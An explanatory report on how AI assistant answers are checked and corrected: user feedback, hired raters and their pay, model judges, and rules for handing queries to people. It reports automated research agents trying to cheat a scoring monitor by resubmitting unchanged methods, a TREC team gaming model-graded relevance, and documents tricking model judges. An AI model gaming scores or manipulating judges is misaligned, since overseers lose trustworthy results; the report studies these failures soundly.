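Here *p_o* is the observed share of matching verdicts and *p_e* is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the 63 answers checked from real conversations. For example, if a judge and a person each approved 80% of answers, they would agree on 68% of them by chance. If they actually agreed on 76%, kappa would be 0.25. So kappa can be low even when raw agreement is fairly high, but a low kappa means that the judge's verdict adds little information beyond the overall approval rate.

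A model used as a judge can prefer a revision that leaves the problem unfixed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro both revisions and asked which was better. They looked at cases where, by the earlier check, only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. In real conversations, Gemini chose that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. With planted errors, the figures were 54.6% and 80.9%.

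The 34% figure is subject to the same doubts as the real-conversation measure, since some of the answers counted as "repaired" may not have been better. The result for planted errors is more reliable, but the judge still failed to choose the large model's repaired answer in 45% of 205 cases. Revisions made without feedback changed style more often, and the researchers think the judge favored their more polished style. They also found that models were worse at judging errors they could not repair by themselves.

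Other studies found similar weaknesses. Shi and colleagues had already found in 2024 that GPT-4 reliably favoured the answers users wanted only when given a checklist of the user's preferences. Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to predict whether users had liked an answer, and all of them predicted "liked" too often. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1% of the answers with positive feedback and 61.5% of those with negative feedback.

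There is good evidence that a specific, correct complaint about an answer helps a model fix it, and there is reason to distrust the reward-model comparisons in Liu and colleagues' study. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers one at a time and did not train a model, so their experiments do not overturn the poor training results on WildBench.

### Corrections for everyone and one user's taste

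Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that feedback can be reasonable and still not be a reason to change the answer other people get. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one with cheese, and replies that it should be vegan. Before their experiment on real conversations, they had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether each piece of feedback would improve the answer for another user who asked the same question. Feedback about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems or missing essentials passed this test, while requests for a different tone or a shorter answer did not.

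Only 47.9% of the negative feedback passed. A person reviewed 165 of the model's decisions, judged 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, and lacked the knowledge to assess the rest. If other services are similar, a company that treats every complaint as a general correction will be wrong about half the time.

One message can also mix both kinds. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into separate points and compare each point with the original request. Let *V*(*x*) be all the answers that fully satisfy request *x*, and *V*(*x*; *c*) those that also satisfy point *c*. The point is a "Fix" if every satisfactory answer must include it:

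$$V(x; c) = V(x)$$

It is a "Spec" if only some satisfactory answers include it:

$$\emptyset \neq V(x; c) \subsetneq V(x)$$

Anything else, such as an unrelated request or a remark too vague to act on, is "Null". Suppose the parent writes, "Under-sixes go free. Could you use bullet points? And when is the last train?" The fare rule is a Fix, because no answer that contradicts it can be right. The request for bullet points is a Spec, and the question about the last train is Null. A language model sorts the points using a written version of this test, so it can make mistakes.

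Neither method shows that the user is right. If the parent had claimed that children under ten travel free, the claim would still be about a fact that matters to every passenger, but an employee would have to check it against the fare rules before changing anything.

### Privacy and consent

Rating a response can share more than the user expects. According to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, the company may train on the entire conversation even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training?* similarly says that when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. A parent who marks down one answer about fares may therefore also share earlier messages about a child's health or school.

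These rules also affect whose feedback reaches the company. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI does not by default train on what business customers type or receive, including through its API. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic excludes incognito chats even when the user has allowed training on other conversations. People who use a model for confidential work, and the mistakes it makes in that work, are therefore likely to be underrepresented in the training data.

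## Using hired raters, and models in their place

Hired raters can check answers that no user complained about, which lets a company estimate its true error rate. If they check 1,000 answers picked at random and find 100 wrong, the company can estimate that between 8% and 12% of all its answers are wrong, provided the raters can recognise a wrong answer.

### From guideline to label

First, the railway chooses which answers to rate. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate, but it will contain few answers on rare subjects such as season-ticket refunds. The railway can sample extra answers on those subjects, as long as it gives each one less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

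Then someone writes the guideline, the instructions that raters follow. If the only instruction is to judge whether an answer is "good", each rater has to decide whether a polite answer with the wrong fare passes. A better guideline defines a correct answer as one that matches the fare rules on the day of the question, and includes directions for finding those rules and some worked borderline cases. Raters practise on answers that an expert has already labelled, and the guideline's author rewrites any instruction that several raters misread.

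Two raters then label each answer without seeing each other's labels. When they disagree, a third rater can cast the deciding vote, or a senior rater can read both explanations and decide. The explanations help show why the raters disagreed. One rater may have overlooked the rule about children under six. But if the guideline doesn't mention a child who turns six during the journey, the railway has to fix it, or other raters will disagree in the same way.

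Finally, someone who knows the fare rules audits a sample of finished labels, including some on which both raters agreed, because two people can make the same mistake. The railway can also mix in answers whose correct labels it already knows and check how often each rater labels them correctly.

### How well two raters agree

A company can use Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, to compare two raters as well. Suppose they label 100 answers, each calls 70 of them good, and they agree on 80. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, both would have said "good" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both would have said "bad" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and

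$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

The raters' agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect. Suppose the assistant improves, each rater calls 90 answers good, and they again agree on 80.

| Answers each rater calls good | Both say good | Both say bad | They disagree | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 58% | 0.52 |
| 90 of 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 82% | −0.11 |

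In the second case, the raters still agree on 80% of answers, but they don't agree on a single bad one, so the railway would have no dependable list of errors to fix. For comparison, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters would give a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement were 50%.

Kappa can also be high when the raters are wrong. If the guideline gives the wrong age limit, two careful raters will both follow it and agree on the wrong answer.

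### Scores, comparisons, rubrics and rewrites

An absolute score, such as a mark from 1 to 5, lets a company check whether answers have improved since last month or fall below a minimum standard. But people use scales differently, so one rater's 4 may be another's 3. A comparison avoids this because the rater only picks the better of two answers. Comparisons suit qualities such as tone, which are hard to put on a scale, and reward models like the one in InstructGPT learn from them. A comparison doesn't show whether the better answer is correct.

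A rubric is a list of criteria that a rater checks one at a time. It suits professional work with several requirements, since it records which ones an answer failed. Rubrics take a long time to write, and a rater who follows one strictly will ignore any fault its author didn't foresee.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains why AI companies now pay for so many rubrics. A program can test whether code runs, but no program can test a financial analysis or advertising copy in the same way, so the companies pay professionals to write rubrics describing what good work requires. The article follows Katya (not her real name), who joined several hundred people on a project for Mercor, a company that sells training data. They made up questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took several hours,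 and other workers reviewed the results.

Rewrites give the model a better answer to imitate, but the rater has to know the right answer and take the time to write it. Raters can also rewrite only the part that went wrong. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay in circe, describes how the essayist's friend did this for mathematics on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. The friend set a problem and supplied the final answer, and the model tried to fill in the steps. He marked the first wrong line and wrote the correct step, and the model continued from there. The model usually needed three or four corrections. This method shows a model exactly where its reasoning failed, but it only works when a problem has a definite answer and the rater can follow every line.

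### Mistakes that raters share

If three raters each label an answer correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. The vote helps much less when the same feature of an answer misleads all three.

Confident wording is one such feature. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive and complex generated answers were, and asked people to mark errors and give overall preferences. Assertive wording distorted people's judgements of how many factual errors an answer contained, and people preferred the more assertive answers. Their overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy and consistency. The paper reports preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes a model more assertive.

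The models in that experiment are now out of date, but better models don't remove the weakness, which is in how people read. A model that writes more fluently could make it worse. Raters need to check claims against a source. Asking them to mark factual errors separately from their overall preference doesn't fully solve the problem, because assertiveness affected those marks too.

Length can also mislead raters. A long answer looks thorough and takes longer to check. If raters prefer the longer answer in 70 of 100 pairs, that alone doesn't show a bias, because longer answers may be more complete. A fairer test is to pad a copy of an answer with sentences that repeat what it already says, then ask raters to choose between the two. If they often prefer the padded copy, they are rewarding length.

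The hardest errors to catch are those the rater doesn't know enough to see. Letting raters say "I can't judge this" is therefore better than making them guess. A second rater with the same training adds little, so the company may have to find an expert.

### Who the raters are

GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, has long employed "generalist raters" to judge Google's search results, according to Outlook Business. In 2023 it began building a team of "super raters" for Google's AI products. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) describes them as writers, teachers and others with advanced degrees in particular fields. Their work included evaluating, editing and rewriting answers from Google's Gemini.

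GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 of Google's AI raters by mid-September 2025. Most public information about this comes from one Wired investigation that other outlets repeated. According to Storyboard18's *Google contractors face lay-offs as over 200 jobs cut in AI division* (2025), raters employed directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through agencies earned $18 to $22 for the same tasks. Generalists earned even less, although they sometimes worked on complex projects. Raters also said strict time limits made them put speed ahead of accuracy.

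Thubron's *Google lays off 200 AI contractors without warning amid worker disputes* also reports that internal documents suggested GlobalLogic might be using its raters' work to train an automatic rater. Replacement by a model is therefore a plausible but unproven reason for the cuts. The cuts also came during a dispute over pay and conditions, and GlobalLogic told some workers that the project was winding down. In the same month, Elon Musk's xAI dismissed 500 people who labelled data for its Grok model and announced that it would prioritise specialist tutors over generalists.

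Specialists can earn much more. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) found Mercor advertising rates from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, with an average of $86 according to Mercor's website. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that some experts earn hundreds of dollars an hour. Mercor's daily payments rose from about $2 million in January 2026 to more than $4 million in August, when The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) put the number of contractors at 30,000. That is about $133 per contractor per day, or an hour and a half of work at January's $86 average, so many of them can't be working full-time.

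These rates make careful rating expensive. If an answer takes three minutes to judge and two raters judge each one, 10,000 answers take 1,000 hours of work. The wages would be $18,000 to $32,000 at the rates GlobalLogic's raters earned, and $86,000 at Mercor's average.

The advertised rate can also overstate what people earn. On Outlier, circe's friend saw $50 an hour advertised, but half his tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. If the model solved one of his own problems too quickly, he wasn't paid for the time he had spent on it. Katya's first Mercor project stopped after two days and never restarted. A contractor in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* said her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over.

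Such conditions affect the labels as well as the workers, because a rater with too little time can't look up a fare rule. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report from the American union CWA, lists unclear evaluation measures and inadequate training alongside time pressure and low pay. The union campaigns for these workers, so its interviews are better evidence that the problems exist than of how common they are. CWA says one of the people it quotes is a search quality rater who works on Google products for another contractor, Telus.

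Long supply chains make it harder to ask questions about the work. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count of almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. Together, five large technology companies use at least 30 of them. Mercor's managers told Katya only that she was working for "the client". A rater who doesn't know what a model is for has to guess at cases the guideline leaves open. Contracts can also end abruptly. In April 2026 the outsourcing firm Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended its work there.

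### Model judges

A model judge costs far less than a person and can rate answers while another model trains. In 2022, Anthropic described constitutional AI, an early and influential method that uses a model as a judge. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a written list of principles, and a model then used such principles to choose between pairs of answers. Those choices replaced human judgements about harmfulness, but people still wrote the principles and judged which answers were helpful.

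Developers now also use rubrics in this way. An expert writes the criteria once, and a model judge applies them to thousands of answers. If criterion *i* has weight *w_i*, and the judge gives *s_i* = 1 when an answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, a simple reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the railway gives 5 points for the right fare rule, 2 for naming the source, 2 for clarity and 1 for politeness. A clear, polite answer that names a source but gets the fare wrong earns 5 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.5. A curt, muddled answer with the right fare and no source earns the same. Training would reward both equally, so the railway should give any answer with a wrong fare a reward of zero. The judge can apply that rule only if it has the correct fare.

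How closely model judges agree with people depends on the task. The judge in Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend's experiments, for example, matched people's verdicts far better on planted errors than on real conversations. A company therefore needs to measure agreement on the kind of question its own users ask, rather than rely on a good result from another task.

### The dispute over search judgements

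Search researchers have examined this question closely because their field relies on relevance judgements. At TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST, teams submit "runs", which are ranked lists of documents for a set of queries. Human assessors grade the documents, and those grades determine each run's score.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) sets out a range of options from purely human judging to full automation. In its pilot experiment, models showed promise at reproducing human grades. The paper gives arguments for and against using models as judges and calls for more research. Researchers who later tested UMBRELA, a tool that grades documents with a language model, concluded that its grades could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well runs perform.

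That conclusion concerns the scores of whole runs, and errors on single documents can cancel out in a run's average. Researchers often compare two orderings of runs with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by all pairs. With 20 runs there are 190 pairs. If a model judge puts the best five runs in exactly the reverse order and gets everything else right, 10 pairs are wrong and

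$$\tau = \frac{180 - 10}{190} \approx 0.89$$

In this invented example, the judge ranks the fifth-best system first, even though the figure looks excellent. That error matters because the best systems are usually the ones researchers most want to tell apart.

*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) disputes the UMBRELA conclusion on other grounds. Grading documents is the same task as ranking them, so a team can use the grading model as the last step of its own search system. One team, WaterlooClarke, did this at TREC to undermine the automatic grades. A system that ranks documents by the same grades later used to score it will do very well whether or not people would find its results useful.

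These papers are from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may grade more accurately. That would reduce the problem, but a judge would still favour systems that share its remaining errors.

*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reviews evidence for and against using models in place of human raters. In one study, model grades correlated strongly with those of trained assessors and were generally better than crowdworkers' grades. Another found that models often miss fine distinctions that people make. A third showed that a document can trick a model into calling it "perfectly relevant" when it isn't, a weakness also covered in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025). The railway's fare pages are unlikely to contain such tricks, but an assistant that searches the open web could encounter them.

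*LLMs as Assessors* describes a compromise that uses a few human grades to estimate the model's confidence in each judgement and sends the uncertain cases to people. This saves work but misses cases where the model is confident and wrong, so people also need to check a random sample.

Such a sample can correct the judge's overall result. Suppose a model judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers, and people check 500 of them at random. They reject 40 answers that the judge passed and pass 10 that it rejected. The judge therefore passed a net 30 too many of the 500, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 84%. The margin of error is about 2.7 points. The 500 human labels alone would have given a margin of about 3.2 points, so in this example the other 9,500 model labels add little precision. The correction also depends on the people being right, so they need the fare rules in front of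 them.

### Models that do the repair work

Models can also do some of the work of fixing what raters find. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that, with little human help, retrained models to reduce failures such as political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) then compared agents' repairs with researchers' ideas. It first appeared in August 2026 under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

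The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy (telling users what pleases them at the expense of the truth). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor, and the agents shared their results for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

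Three to five benchmarks, which are fixed tests with a scoring method, measured each behaviour. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

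For all ten behaviours, the leading method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers then asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

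Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. If the scores of 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. Researchers at large AI companies might also have done better with more time and resources. The study gives much stronger evidence that agents can find useful repairs than that they are better researchers.

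An agent used about $4 of model time an hour, while a researcher earned $150 an hour. Five agents running for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The agents' figure excludes the cost of the processors used for training.

The agents also tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result, but the 39 include only the cheating that the monitor caught.

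In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some training on good behaviour, and the audit covered only those ten behaviours.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research is most dangerous where success is hard to check, because a convincing result may contain errors that neither people nor other models notice. Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing benchmarks partly for this reason. They propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. If nobody has written a test for a new or rare failure,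 the agents have no score to improve.

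## Deciding when a person should take over a query

Rating answers and retraining a model can improve next month's answers, but a parent about to board a train needs the right fare now. The railway can't afford to have clerks read every conversation and step in when the model fails, so it needs a deferral rule for choosing which queries go to a person.

### What can trigger a takeover

The most obvious trigger is a request from the user, who presses a button or types "Can I talk to someone?" Relying on requests misses people who believe a wrong answer, because they have no reason to ask. It also sends clerks easy questions from people who prefer to deal with a person.

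Software can also count failures within a conversation and call a clerk after, say, the second complaint. Hong and colleagues found that users usually leave after a poor reply to their first complaint, so for most people this is too late.

Low confidence can trigger a takeover without any action from the user. Engineers can estimate confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from how often several sampled answers agree, or by asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This trigger misses any error the model makes with high confidence.

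A company may want people to handle sensitive subjects, such as accidents or threats of self-harm. A filter for these subjects misses ordinary questions with serious consequences. For example, a parent who asks about the last train may have no other way to get a child home. The filter may also send a query to a clerk when someone only wants directions to a hospital.

Finally, the software can require a person's approval before an irreversible action, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) lists changes to a company's records among the features that make some customer requests hard. But a wrong answer about a fare changes no record, so this check wouldn't catch it, and the parent would still buy a ticket the child didn't need.

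A company can use all five triggers together, but each one adds work for the clerks. To decide how sensitive to make them, it has to compare the cost of an error with the cost of a person's time.

### The deferral rule

Let *e_m* be the model's error rate on a certain kind of query and *e_h* the clerk's. Let *C* be the cost of an error and *H* the cost of having a clerk handle the query. If the model answers, the expected cost is *e_m* × *C*. If the clerk answers, it is *H* + *e_h* × *C*. The clerk is the cheaper choice when

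$$(e_m - e_h)\,C > H, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad e_m > e_h + \frac{H}{C}$$

Suppose an error costs $20, having a clerk handle a query costs $4, and clerks get 5% of answers wrong. The threshold for handing a query to a clerk is then a model error rate of 0.05 + 4/20, or 25%. Including errors, a clerk costs an average of $5 per query. The model costs an average of $6 on queries it gets wrong 30% of the time, and $4 on those it gets wrong 20% of the time.

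The threshold depends heavily on the cost of a mistake. If a mistake makes a family miss a $500 connection, the threshold falls to 5.8%. If a mistake costs $4, the threshold is 105%, so the railway should never hand the query over. *H* should also include the cost of the parent's wait, so the threshold rises as the queue for a clerk gets longer.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simpler version that assumes the person is always right. Under that assumption, the model should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − *H*/*C*, which with the railway's costs means whenever its chance of being wrong is above 20%. If the railway used this threshold, it would ignore the clerks' own mistakes and so send them queries that the model would have handled more cheaply.

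They also prove that costs rise when a model's estimate of its own accuracy is consistently too high or too low. If the railway's model overestimates its accuracy by 10 points, it hands over a query only when its true error rate passes 35%. A query with a true error rate of 32% therefore stays with the model and costs $6.40 instead of $5.

### Answering only when confidence is high

In selective prediction, a model answers when its confidence is above a cutoff and otherwise declines. Raising the cutoff usually lowers the error rate among its answers, but it also lowers the share of queries the model answers. Engineers can plot the error rate against this share to choose a cutoff.

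In the invented example below, engineers have sorted 1,000 queries by the model's confidence in its answer, highest first, and checked each answer. Using the costs above, the last column shows the total cost if the model answers everything down to that row and clerks handle the rest.

| Queries, by confidence | Model's errors in this group | Share answered so far | Error rate so far | Total cost |
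|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 4 | 20% | 2.0% | $4,080 |
| 201–400 | 10 | 40% | 3.5% | $3,280 |
| 401–600 | 20 | 60% | 5.7% | $2,680 |
| 601–800 | 56 | 80% | 11.3% | $2,800 |
| 801–1,000 | 90 | 100% | 18.0% | $3,600 |

The cheapest choice is for the model to answer 600 queries and hand over 400. This matches the rule, since the error rates in the last two groups are 28% and 45%, both above the 25% threshold. The average error rate over all queries is 18%, so a railway that applied the rule to the average would hand over nothing and pay $920 more.

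The 600 answers still contain 34 errors, and a stricter cutoff is a poor way to catch them. Handing the 200 most confident answers to clerks would cost $800, and at a 5% error rate the clerks would make 10 mistakes where the model made 4.

These confident errors can persist even when the confidence figures are accurate on average. In a calibrated model, for example, 95% of the answers given with 95% confidence are right. Among 1,000 such answers, 50 are wrong, and all 50 could be about children's tickets. The model would then be wrong every time on that subject while still being calibrated overall, and no parent who asked about it would reach a clerk. Only a complaint or a random check by a rater would reveal the error.

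### Learning where a person does better

Selective prediction uses only the model's confidence to decide which questions to hand over, but whether a handover is worthwhile also depends on the clerk's error rate. Suppose the model gets 30% of answers wrong on both local fares and foreign connections, while clerks get 2% wrong on fares and 28% wrong on foreign connections. If each error costs $20, handing over a fare question saves an average of $5.60 in errors, which is more than the $4 the clerk's work costs. Handing over a question about foreign connections also costs $4 but saves only 40 cents.

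Learning to defer addresses this by training the decision to hand over on records of what people got right. Madras and colleagues developed the idea in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained two parts together: a classifier that answers, and a "rejector" that decides whether to pass the case to an expert. If *r*(*x*) is 1 when the system hands over query *x* and 0 when it answers, the railway would want to minimise

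$$E\Big[(1 - r(x))\,C\,\mathbf{1}[\text{model wrong}] + r(x)\,\big(H + C\,\mathbf{1}[\text{clerk wrong}]\big)\Big]$$

Here **1**[ ] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. Standard training adjusts weights in small steps, so it can't easily minimise a count of errors, which changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag therefore derived a smooth substitute and proved it consistent, meaning that with enough data, minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the error count itself.

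The method needs examples of the expert's decisions, but a railway's records may be biased. If clerks receive only the hardest queries, the records will make clerks look less accurate than they would be on ordinary ones. The railway could avoid this by sending clerks a small random sample of all queries.

Both papers predate current language models and deal with predictions that are easier to mark right or wrong than a paragraph of advice. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later extensions to several experts, limits on each person's workload, and question answering with language models.

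### Tests of current models

A customer-service agent is a language model that can also act through software tools, for example by changing a booking. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of such agents. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a company's written policy while it looks up and changes records. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and when it attempted each retail task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them, though these scores are now out of date.

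*TabAgent* (2026) shows that τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, includes a tool that transfers the customer to a person. But τ-bench's scoring can't establish whether an agent transfers customers at the right time. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent passes if the database ends in exactly the correct state and the agent's replies contain the required information. An agent that transfers a customer it could have helped leaves the order unchanged and fails, but the score doesn't distinguish this from other failures. An agent that refuses a customer it should have transferred could still pass if the correct outcome is an unchanged database.

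Other weaknesses make τ-bench a poor basis for setting a handover rule. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports that the original still contains tasks with no solution or no single correct result. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had people play the customers and found that the simulated customers behaved differently. This difference matters because several takeover triggers depend on when customers complain or ask for help.

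DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju directly tested how models decide whether to hand over to a person. They asked eight models from four families to make yes-or-no predictions from real records, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each prompt included a figure for how accurate a prediction in that situation would be. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the decision to a person.

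The researchers estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it handed over half of its predictions. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. For Qwen3.5, the smaller model had the lower threshold, 56% against 81%. Two models had estimated thresholds above 100%, meaning that, according to the fitted line, they would hand over more than half of their predictions even when those were certain to be right. A company therefore can't infer a model's threshold from its size or its maker.

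Without the accuracy figure, models had to rely on their own estimates. They were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and situation (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy was close to the true figure (80% versus 78%), but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 points on toxic comments.

The researchers then set the cost of an error at four times the cost of a person's work, which made 75% the right threshold. They counted how often two models made the cheaper choice.

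| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Also the relative cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Also more reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Apart from one borderline case, training Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations raised its score to 100%, including on a subject it had not trained on. But the calculation needed an accuracy figure from the prompt. Without that figure, the trained model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. A company can do the same arithmetic in ordinary software. The training did not solve the harder problem of estimating how likely an answer is to be wrong.

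**Missing information.** In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice that they need help partway through a task. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent could ask questions through a tool called ask_human. A language model replied with the missing fact if the question was about it, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

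The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, the share of missing facts it obtained, and the share of its questions that were relevant.

| Model | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts obtained | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database tasks* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
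| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| *Programming tasks* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The GPT models rarely asked questions and acted on wrong assumptions instead. Gemini asked more on the database tasks, but many of its questions were too broad. An agent had to obtain every missing fact to pass, so the drop in solved tasks makes the models look less skilled than they were. The share of missing facts obtained is a better guide to when a person should take over, and even the best model failed to obtain almost two in five.

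Asking for one fact is also a smaller step than handing over a whole query. Because every task required help, the test doesn't show how often an agent would call a person when it didn't need help. These models date from early 2026, and later ones may do better. Trinh and colleagues also found that training could improve a smaller model's questions, and that the gains carried over between the two kinds of task.

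In one of their checks, the share of missing facts that Claude Opus 4.6 obtained fell from 61% to 11% when it saw only the database task's description and couldn't explore the database. A rule that sorts queries before the model starts work would therefore miss most gaps of this kind.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proposes deciding while the model is still writing. The system keeps updating its estimate of how likely the answer is to succeed and hands the query over once continuing no longer seems worthwhile. In a first test on code, this did better than checking finished answers at the same cost. But the test handed queries from a small model to a larger one, so it left out the wait for a person and that person's wages. A test of human takeover also has to count the person's time, as *HAS-Bench* (2026) does when it compares different levels of human participation.

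### Errors that recur across users

The deferral rule applies to one query at a time, so it doesn't account for the combined cost of small errors that affect many people. Suppose a failure costs $0.20, perhaps because a passenger has to look up a platform number elsewhere. Paying a clerk $4 to prevent it is never worthwhile, but if the same failure happens thousands of times, it may be worthwhile to pay an expert once to correct its cause.

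To find such errors, the railway can collect failed queries from complaints, raters' checks and takeovers. Software can use an embedding model to group queries with similar meanings. An employee then reads a few queries from each group, looks for a shared cause, counts the cases and sends the largest or most damaging groups to someone who knows the rules.

The employee's check matters because similarly worded questions can fail for different reasons. "Does a five-year-old need a ticket?" and "Does a dog need a ticket?" may end up in the same group but depend on different rules. "What would a couple with a toddler pay?" may end up in another group, although it depends on the same rule as the first question. Trinh and colleagues sorted over 3,600 records of failures and found that different model families failed in different ways, so a company that changes its model should sort and count its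 failures again.

If a fix costs $50 and each failure costs $0.20, the fix pays for itself after

$$\frac{50}{0.20} = 250 \text{ recurrences}$$

At ten failures a day, it takes 25 days to reach 250 failures. At one a week, it takes almost five years, by which time the fare rules may have changed. If only half of such fixes work, the railway needs to expect 500 recurrences. For an error that costs $20, three recurrences are enough.

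The 250 must be failures that would happen after the fix, so past counts help only if the question recurs, and many questions may not. Past counts also understate the number of failures. In the earlier invented example, users pressed thumbs-down on 0.8% of wrong answers, so 250 failures would produce about two thumbs-downs. A railway that waited for 250 thumbs-downs would already have given about 31,000 wrong answers.

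### How many people would takeover need?

Takeover gets expensive at the scale of ChatGPT. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. If 1% of them fail and a person needs five minutes for each, that makes 25 million takeovers and 125 million minutes of work a day, or about 260,000 eight-hour shifts. If each employee works five days a week, the company needs about 365,000 people. At $4 per takeover, it would pay $100 million a day.

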